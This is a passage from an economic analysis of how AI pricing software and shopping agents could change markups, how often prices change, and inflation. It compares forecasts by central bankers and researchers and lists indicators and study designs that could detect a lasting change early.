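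Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, set out a similar range of outcomes in July. In *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), he argues that households will learn only gradually how AI affects their incomes, so the early rise in spending may be small. He also expects data centres to raise energy prices until supply grows. He does not discuss how firms set prices. Panetta discussed pricing in his own July speech, but mostly in connection with interest rates. He noted that higher markups could lower the equilibrium interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

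Officials have good reason to look at investment first, because the sums are large and already visible. The five biggest American investors in data centres spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024 and may spend almost $1 trillion a year by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). All private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year. Weaker housing investment has so far offset much of the increase, and the article describes AI's effect on the economy as moderate heating.

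Cingari reports that Goldman Sachs expects higher electricity costs to add 0.2 percentage points to American inflation in 2026 and 0.15 in 2027. Data centres account for only part of that. Even so, the 2026 figure is about five times the whole petrol effect in the table and not far below one year's effect in the broad case.

### How other AI effects could hide or mimic pricing software

Productivity gains could hide a rise in markups. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the shop's item by 4%, from 75 to 72 euros, while pricing software raises the margin from 25 to 27.50. The price falls from 100 to 99.50, but it would have fallen to 97 if the margin had stayed the same.

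The same thing could happen across the economy. If productivity grows 0.9 points faster than in the 2010s, wages keep growing at the same pace and firms pass on the whole saving, inflation will be 0.9 points lower each year. Higher markups in the broad case would add 0.28 points, so inflation would still fall, and the total alone would not show that markups had risen.

Low overall inflation can also hide rising prices in part of the economy. In the model by Brault and colleagues, AI makes workers in one sector more productive, so that sector's prices fall but it needs fewer workers. The central bank cuts interest rates to protect their jobs, which raises prices in the other sector. If the AI sector is large enough, overall inflation can still be zero or negative. The model doesn't include pricing software, but low overall inflation would hide a rise in markups outside the AI sector in the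 same way.

The investment boom can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a shop sells phones for 600 euros that it bought for 500. More expensive chips raise the wholesale price of its next delivery to 550 euros, and the shop immediately raises its own price to 650. Its margin on each phone already in stock rises from 100 to 150 euros, but only until the new phones arrive. If the shop had recently bought pricing software, an economist who measured margins during those weeks could easily attribute the 50% increase to the software.

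Comparisons between industries are open to the same error. Abo-Zaid found that after late 2022, producer prices rose faster in American industries whose work AI is better able to do, by roughly 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year. The broad case falls within that range, with prices in the affected industries rising by 2.5% over three years, or about 0.8 points a year. Finance and information are among the heaviest users of AI in general and also post many AI pricing jobs. A study that compared inflation in industries with more and less AI pricing might therefore find a gap of the expected size even if AI pricing had not raised prices.

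The effects of AI-driven pricing are also hard to judge as they happen. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) calls recognising structural change in real time one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers. He was speaking about productivity, which statisticians have measured for decades, but they have no comparable series for the use of pricing software.

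### Where the forecasts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from evidence about different periods and markets.

| Forecast | Holder | Main evidence | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices react more to interest rates | Avaradi and colleagues | American industries, 2010–2019 | Adoption keeps growing |
| Prices move more, with little effect on inflation so far | Lombardelli and Patel | British hotels, 2005–2025 | Competition stays strong |
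| Prices stay above the competitive level | Brown and MacKay | Simulation of five American online retailers, 2018–2019 | Rivals stay slower and few new sellers enter |
| Inflation is a point higher after ten years | Abo-Zaid | American inflation, 2007–2025 | Costs and markups keep rising |
| Shopping agents hold prices down | Lombardelli and Patel | No measurement for AI agents | Most customers use them |

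The forecasts of Avaradi and colleagues and of Lombardelli and Patel are compatible because one is about how strongly prices react to interest rate changes and the other is about how fast prices rise on average.

Higher markups in petrol and stable prices in hotels are compatible too, because a driver may have only two stations to choose from while a tourist can compare dozens of hotels. Even the disagreement inside the Fed is largely about timing, since investment can raise prices for a few years before productivity lowers them. But the Fed has to set interest rates now, and if it cut them in expectation of productivity gains that came late, it would add to inflation. Many of Warsh's colleagues have signalled support for raising rates further, possibly at the December meeting.

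Shopping agents and pricing software work against each other when both are used in the same market. Markups there will fall if customers become more likely to leave a seller that raises its price, and rise if they become less likely to. The result will probably differ between goods that an agent can order from anywhere and goods like petrol, where it can only choose among nearby stations.

The evidence on producer prices also conflicts. Abo-Zaid finds higher inflation in American industries more exposed to AI, but cites a study by Borowski and colleagues that found lower producer-price inflation in European industries that had adopted more AI. Exposure and adoption are different measures, and the United States is further into the investment boom, so the two findings may describe different stages of that boom. Otherwise, one of them is wrong about whether AI raises or lowers costs.

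The forecasts differ most on whether inflation stays higher. Lombardelli and Patel expect it to only if firms keep finding new ways to use customer data, while Abo-Zaid expects inflation to settle at a higher rate. A central bank with a 2% target would normally raise interest rates until inflation came back down, whatever the cause, so Abo-Zaid's forecast also requires the bank to respond too weakly for years. That is possible, because higher rates may do little to slow the AI boom. Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor quoted in Marketplace's *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026), doubts that raising rates by an extra half a percentage point would reduce AI investment much.

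## Which indicators would show a lasting change early

If pricing software permanently changes how prices behave, the change should appear first in who uses the software, later in how firms reprice and in their margins, and last in the Phillips curve. The table lists the indicators in the order they would probably move. Its thresholds are rough judgements, not official limits.

| Indicator | Data and delay | Latest known reading | Reading that would signal a shift | Likeliest false alarm |
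|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Firm surveys, about three months; no regular data on vendors' shares | 21% of British firms, 31% planned within a year | Most competing sellers in a market use the software, or one vendor serves a third of them | Firms count simple rules, or managers override the software |
| Price changes per month or day | Website prices, next day; official records, often years | Euro area in 2024: near the old level for goods, 2 points above it for services | 3 points above the 2010–19 average for a year, with low inflation and more small changes | A surge in costs |
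| How rivals' prices move together | Hourly or daily website prices, next day | US online shops, 2018–19: fast sellers repriced 13% and 34% more often after a slow rival did | Rivals follow each other within hours when costs are flat | Shared costs or promotions |
| Household expectations | Surveys, a few months | 44% in Britain expect to pay more because of such pricing | Expected inflation rises while food and fuel inflation does not | Dearer food or fuel |
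| Price differences between customers | Volunteer shopping tests, weeks | Instacart, 2025: 13% gap on items with several prices | The same people pay more in repeated tests | Random price tests |
| Time for costs to reach prices | Daily prices, after a dated cost change | Canadian tariffs, 2025: 105 days to add 6% | A third less time for a similar shock in the same sector | Publicity about the shock |
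| Margins of adopters and others | Prices, costs and adoption dates, a year or more | German petrol, 2016–18: +15% | Margins rise after adoption, most where all rivals adopt | Costs fall for another reason |
| Phillips curve slope | Inflation and output, decades | US model: 0.02 in 2019, 0.10 in 2022 | Steeper while inflation is near 2% | High inflation or a tight labour market |

Household expectations and the frequency of price changes are the easiest indicators to misread, because ordinary inflation also moves them. Comparing margins before and after a known adoption date carries the least risk of misreading, but the data arrive late.

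### Who uses the software, and who sells it

British firms told Lombardelli and Patel that they expected use of market-responsive pricing to rise by ten percentage points in a year, a period that ends this winter. If the Bank of England repeats its question, the answers will show whether that rise happened.

A national adoption rate can hide whether competing firms use pricing software. Suppose 9 of 30 cinemas, spread over ten towns with three cinemas each, buy the software. If the nine are in different towns, none of them compete with each other. If they fill three towns, every cinema in those towns uses the software, as every station did in the German petrol markets where margins rose by almost 40%. It also matters whether competitors use the same vendor. In the American study of rented flats, users' rents rose with the share of neighbours on the same program but showed no clear link to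 the share on the other program.

Prices may not stay high even if many competitors adopt pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which many participants chose to hand their pricing to an algorithm that charges the monopoly price when it plays against a copy of itself. Where this meant giving up control for a whole game, prices started higher than in the other groups. But prices fell in later games wherever the algorithm was available, as some participants kept overriding it and others undercut it, which discouraged further adoption. The researchers add that firms convinced the software is profitable would adopt it more, so the experiment may understate the risk.

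### More price changes, for the wrong reason

Online prices are the quickest data on repricing. Osbat (2022) notes that economists can analyse yesterday's online prices today, and can collect them several times a day to study dynamic pricing. Official price records take longer to become available. When a network of European central banks reported on price setting in July 2023, it still had no official records of the 2022 surge.

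The ECB's *Summary of the key findings of the Price-setting Microdata Analysis* (2023) provides a baseline. It reports that the share of euro-area prices changing each month, excluding sales, had no trend from 2005 to 2019. The share was about one percentage point higher than usual in 2008–09 and one point lower in 2014–17, so a lasting rise of three points would stand out. Economists would need to compare each month with the same month of earlier years, because the share is normally four points higher in January than in other months.

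Cost surges are the main source of false alarms. In a monthly survey of French manufacturers, the share that reported changing their prices was 10 to 15% between 2012 and 2021, but close to 50% in April 2022. Rising costs explain that jump much better than pricing software, which could hardly have spread so fast.

It is uncertain how much inflation it takes to cause such a jump. In the ECB network's models, steady inflation has little effect on repricing until it passes 5 or 6%, and a sudden cost increase has to exceed 15% to make repricing much more frequent. Euro-area inflation is now below 4%, and the 18% rise in energy prices over the past year adds only 1.8% to a firm's costs if energy makes up a tenth of them. By those models, a large jump in repricing this winter would need another explanation. However, the models describe the calm years before 2020, and in Blanco and colleagues' model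 repricing responds to inflation more gradually, so a rise of one or two points in repricing would prove little.

A larger share of small price changes would be better evidence of pricing software than any rise in how often prices change. High inflation made European firms reprice more often without making each change smaller, whereas software that lowers the cost of repricing should produce many small changes. From 2010 to 2019, only 14% of euro-area price changes were smaller than 2% in either direction. If that share rose to 25% in a sector, it would point to software.

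Shoppers can also raise the frequency of price changes by moving online, where prices change more often, as Strasser and colleagues point out. Suppose 20% of online prices and 8% of shop prices change each month. If the online share of spending grows from 15% to 30%, the overall frequency rises from 9.8% to 11.6%, even though no seller changes prices more often. Lenzu notes that the Phillips curve can likewise shift because spending moves towards industries with flexible prices. For a central bank the extra flexibility is real, but pricing software did not cause it. Economists can separate shifts in spending from changes in how sellers set prices by holding each sector's share of spending fixed, which requires individual prices and data on each sector's costs.

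### Whether rivals follow each other

A shop that reprices often isn't necessarily watching its rivals. Tadigotla treats how often a shop can change its prices and how quickly it sees rivals' prices as separate limits. A shop might change its prices every hour using week-old information about its competitors, or see a competitor's new price at once and be unable to respond for several days.

One way to measure how closely sellers follow each other is to correlate each product's price with the market average over time. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) does this and infers that a seller uses an algorithm if the correlation passes a threshold. Markets with more of these sellers had higher prices where customers could compare products easily, but lower prices where comparing was difficult. A high correlation therefore doesn't show whether customers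 are paying more.

Correlated prices don't prove that sellers use an algorithm. Two shops that buy from the same wholesaler and add 40% to its price will have perfectly correlated prices even if neither looks at the other's. A researcher who identifies algorithm users by how closely their prices follow rivals' prices cannot then cite that pattern as an effect of the software.

A better measure would record how soon one shop changes its price after another does, using only periods when costs were flat. Brown and MacKay's allergy-medicine data give a baseline, though they used a three-day window and software can now react in minutes. Responses to price cuts deserve the most attention, because German petrol stations became quicker to match a rival's cuts, but not its increases, once both had adopted pricing software.

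### Timing a cost change in both directions

To measure how quickly costs reach customers, economists need a cost change of known size and date, preferably one that later reverses. Spain's temporary cut in value added tax on selected foods met these conditions. The government announced the cut on 27 December 2022, introduced it on 1 January 2023, and restored the old rates in two steps over the following two years. Forteza, Prades and Roca (2025) tracked the daily online prices of roughly 21,000 food products throughout this period in *Analyzing VAT pass-through in Spain using web-scraped supermarket data and machine learning*.

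If a government repeated such a tax change after supermarkets had bought pricing software, the same method would show whether the supermarkets reacted sooner. The main risk is that shops change prices unusually fast when the press and the public are watching, as they may be when the tax is on food.

The ECB network's figure of 8.5% of prices changing each month is a rough baseline for ordinary times. At that rate, a 1% rise in every firm's costs would raise prices by about 0.65% within a year. If 15% of prices changed each month, the increase would be 0.86%.

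Prices that rise faster than they fall would point to pricing software only if the gap widened after firms adopted it. Between 2010 and 2019, oil supply shocks that raised euro-area prices had more lasting effects than shocks that lowered them. That difference became statistically significant only after two years, so a test of software's effect would need to follow prices for at least that long.

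### Customers' prices and customers' expectations

Groundwork Collaborative tested Instacart and found that shoppers saw different prices, but it could not link the differences to who the shoppers were. Repeating a test with the same volunteers would help show whether the differences are random. If a shop picks at random between two prices for each item, a shopper has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the higher price on all ten items in a basket. If the same shopper gets the higher prices every week, the cause is probably not chance, although the shop may be keeping customers in the same test group for months. A stronger sign that prices depend on the shopper would be that people with similar shopping histories pay similar prices.

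Households' inflation expectations could change early, because people see prices every day. Savagar and colleagues cite work by Cavallo and others which found that consumers pay more attention to shop prices than to official inflation figures. This also makes expectations an unreliable sign of pricing software's effects, because higher food and energy prices would raise them this winter whatever technology shops use. Researchers would learn more by comparing the expectations of people who shop mostly where prices change daily with those of people who don't, provided both groups buy similar things.

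### Margins, and why productivity figures can hide them

Outside a few industries such as petrol, economists have to estimate margins from company accounts, which arrive months later.

Many studies of firms that adopt AI measure productivity by revenue, and Lenzu warns that this mixes efficiency with pricing power. Suppose a shop with ten staff sells 1,000 items a week at 10 euros. It buys pricing software, raises the price to 11 euros and sells 950. Revenue per worker rises from 1,000 to 1,045 euros, so the shop seems 4.5% more productive, although each worker sells 5% fewer items. A central bank that read the 4.5% as a cost saving would expect lower inflation, even though customers are paying more.

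Lenzu also cites early evidence that firms use AI more in work that brings in revenue, such as marketing and customer support, than in production. If so, the confusion could be common. Researchers can avoid it by recording prices and quantities separately, which scanner data allow for groceries.

### Comparing markets in the same months

Most false alarms in the table come from economy-wide shocks, such as an energy shock. Economists can largely remove the effects of these shocks by comparing markets with high and low adoption of AI pricing software over the same months, before and after the software arrives.

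Suppose cinemas in one group of cities adopt pricing software in 2027 and cinemas in another group do not. Inflation happens to rise that year. The figures show the share of ticket prices that change each month.

| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities where cinemas adopt | 8% | 15% | +7 points |
| Cities where they do not | 6% | 9% | +3 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 6 points | +4 points |

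The estimated effect of the software is four points, because the test subtracts both the general rise and the gap that already existed between the two groups. Looking only at the adopters would give seven points, and comparing the two groups only in 2028 would give six.

Comparing sectors with high and low adoption of pricing software works only if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption can fail badly. Europe's inflation surge raised the monthly frequency of price changes by 3.5 to 4 percentage points more for food than for services. Anyone who treated food as the high-adoption sector would have attributed that difference to software, even if no supermarket had bought any. Researchers can check the assumption by running the same comparison on an earlier surge, before anyone adopted the software. If the difference isn't close to zero, the two sectors are a bad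 match.

The adopters and non-adopters being compared should also be in separate markets. In the headphone example, the faster software raised both shops' prices, but the shop using it ended up cheaper than its rival. Only a comparison with a town where neither shop has the software would reveal the increase.

The closest existing study, by Avaradi and colleagues, compares industries using job advertisements and industry-wide prices. An advertisement may show only that a firm plans to adopt AI pricing software. A stronger study would track individual prices and record the month each firm began using the software.

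Some new American laws take effect on dates that firms did not choose. New Jersey will stop shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027. If chains keep installing them in Pennsylvania, researchers could compare shops on both sides of the border that still have paper labels, and check whether prices start to differ between lunchtime and evening only in those that switch to electronic ones. They would need to record shelf prices in both states before February 2027, because they could not collect them afterwards.

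Such a comparison estimates how adopters differ from others, but a model is needed to turn that difference into an effect on national inflation. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes the same difficulty with regional estimates of the Phillips curve, which are more credible than national ones but address a narrower question.

### Why the Phillips curve would move last

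So many things move inflation that economists need decades of data to measure its link with output. If they regress inflation on output, the standard error of the slope, which is its typical estimation error, is roughly

standard error = other swings in inflation / (swings in output × √number of quarters)

Suppose other influences typically move inflation by one percentage point at an annual rate, and output typically strays 2% from normal. Ten years of data, or 40 quarters, then give a standard error of 1 / (2 × √40), or about 0.08, for the estimated response of inflation to output.

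Blanco and colleagues put the slope of the American Phillips curve at 0.02 a quarter in early 2019. If costs rise 1% for each 1% rise in output, output 1% above normal adds 0.08 points to annual inflation, which is no larger than the error. If software tripled the slope, the effect would be 0.24 points, and an economist would need about 20 years of data before the change and another 20 after it to detect the difference with the usual confidence. By contrast, a sample of 10,000 prices is enough to estimate the share that changes in a month to within about 0.6 points, or somewhat less precisely if large chains reprice many products together.

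That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the economist can observe expected inflation and how far output is from normal. Vansteenberghe cites work by Kleibergen and Mavroeidis in which the range of plausible values for price stickiness had no upper limit, so the data could not rule out prices that hardly ever change.

A competent central bank makes the slope of the Phillips curve harder to estimate, according to an argument by McLeay and Tenreyro that Vansteenberghe discusses. If the bank raises interest rates whenever it sees a boom coming, there are few booms from which to estimate the slope. Most of the remaining swings come from cost increases, which raise inflation while output falls, so the curve looks flat. Even if pricing software steepened the curve, the estimate might not change, because the bank had reacted more firmly.

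A change in the estimated slope of the Phillips curve may be due to the labour market. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025) estimates an American slope of −0.71 before the pandemic and −1.04 after it. The minus sign means that inflation falls as slack in the labour market grows. But a second model, which lets the slope depend on the labour market, gives −1.01 whenever vacancies outnumber unemployed workers. The curve may therefore have kept the same shape, with the economy spending more time on its steep part after 2020.

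### What firms tell the Bank of England

Bank of England staff regularly visit companies and write reports on what managers say about demand, costs, margins and prices. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Rawat (2026), in *Artificial intelligence meets business intelligence*, used a language model, GPT-5.4, to turn these reports into numbers. The archive holds 66,820 reports from January 2005 to September 2026. To save money, the researchers analysed a random third of the reports up to 2025 and all those from 2026.

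For each report, the model scores the firm's price changes over the past 3 to 12 months, and the changes it expects over the next 3 to 12, on a scale from −100 to 100. It then divides the score among six causes: energy, other input costs, labour, demand, changes in profit margins, and responses to competitors. A cause counts only if the notes explicitly link it to the firm's prices. The model classes the rest as unexplained.

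The average score closely follows consumer price inflation and is highly correlated with the scores that Bank staff assign by hand. It turned earlier in 2016 and 2021. The latest reports describe marked cost increases after the conflict in the Middle East, though these have so far been less widespread and persistent than in 2022.

Two of the six causes are relevant to pricing software. If firms widened their margins or followed competitors more while their costs were flat, the scores could show it within weeks, long before company accounts did. But the scores would not show whether software was the reason. Researchers could check whether each firm in the same archive mentions pricing software, which would give a history going back to 2005.

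That history would be easy to misread. The median report grew from 585 words in 2005 to 1,254 recently, so mentions of software would become more common even if its use did not. The reports cover 2,000 to 3,000 firms a year and overrepresent manufacturers and medium-sized firms compared with British business as a whole, whereas much of the concern about pricing software involves large retailers. Managers may also avoid mentioning a tool that interests regulators.

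### The missing records

Economists now have daily website prices, weekly till data for about half of Britain's grocery market, firm surveys and written notes from company visits. They mostly lack a record of which firms use which pricing programs, and since when. Calder-Wang and Kim had to assemble such a record for American flats, and Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had to infer one for German petrol stations from changes in how the stations set prices.

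When researchers guess which firms use pricing software, they can underestimate its effect. Suppose a fifth of the firms they label as users don't have the software, and a fifth of those they label as non-users do. If the software adds 4 percentage points to the monthly frequency of price changes, the measured gap will be only 2.4 points.

A few extra questions in existing surveys could fill much of the gap. Firms would name their pricing software vendor, give the month they started using the software, and report whether it sets prices or only recommends them. Following Tadigotla, separate questions should cover how often the program reprices and how recent its information about rivals is. The answers would also show when many competitors share one vendor.

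Two other gaps in the data are harder to close. Britain's till data don't show what each customer paid. Outsiders also can't see most firms' marginal costs, so the data are weakest for margins, the indicator that is hardest to misread.

### Readings that would favour each forecast

More frequent price changes fit several of the forecasts equally well. Those forecasts differ on what happens to margins and on whether prices fall as readily as they rise.

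| Forecast | Readings that would favour it | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices react more to interest rates (Avaradi and colleagues) | After a rate surprise, prices in high-adoption sectors move sooner, both up and down, and the gap was absent before adoption | The gap already existed before the software arrived |
| Prices vary more, with little effect on inflation (Lombardelli and Patel) | More small changes in both directions, wider differences between customers, average prices paid in line with other sectors | Margins rise after adoption |
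| Prices stay above the competitive level (Brown and MacKay) | Fast sellers respond to slow ones within hours, slow sellers stay slow, and margins rise once in the whole market and stay there | Slow sellers catch up, or new sellers enter and margins fall back |
| Inflation stays higher for a decade (Abo-Zaid) | Margins and costs keep rising year after year in many sectors | Margins rise once and level off |
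| Shopping agents hold prices down (Lombardelli and Patel) | Margins fall most for goods that an agent can order from anywhere, and sellers' prices converge | Shops charge people who use agents less and everyone else more |

If petrol is a guide, margins may stay flat for about a year after all the competing sellers have adopted pricing programs, so a market that fits Lombardelli and Patel's forecast in its first year could fit Brown and MacKay's in its third. Sellers' prices can also converge because customers' agents buy elsewhere when a shop charges more, in which case margins would fall, or because the shops' programs match each other, in which case margins would hold or rise.
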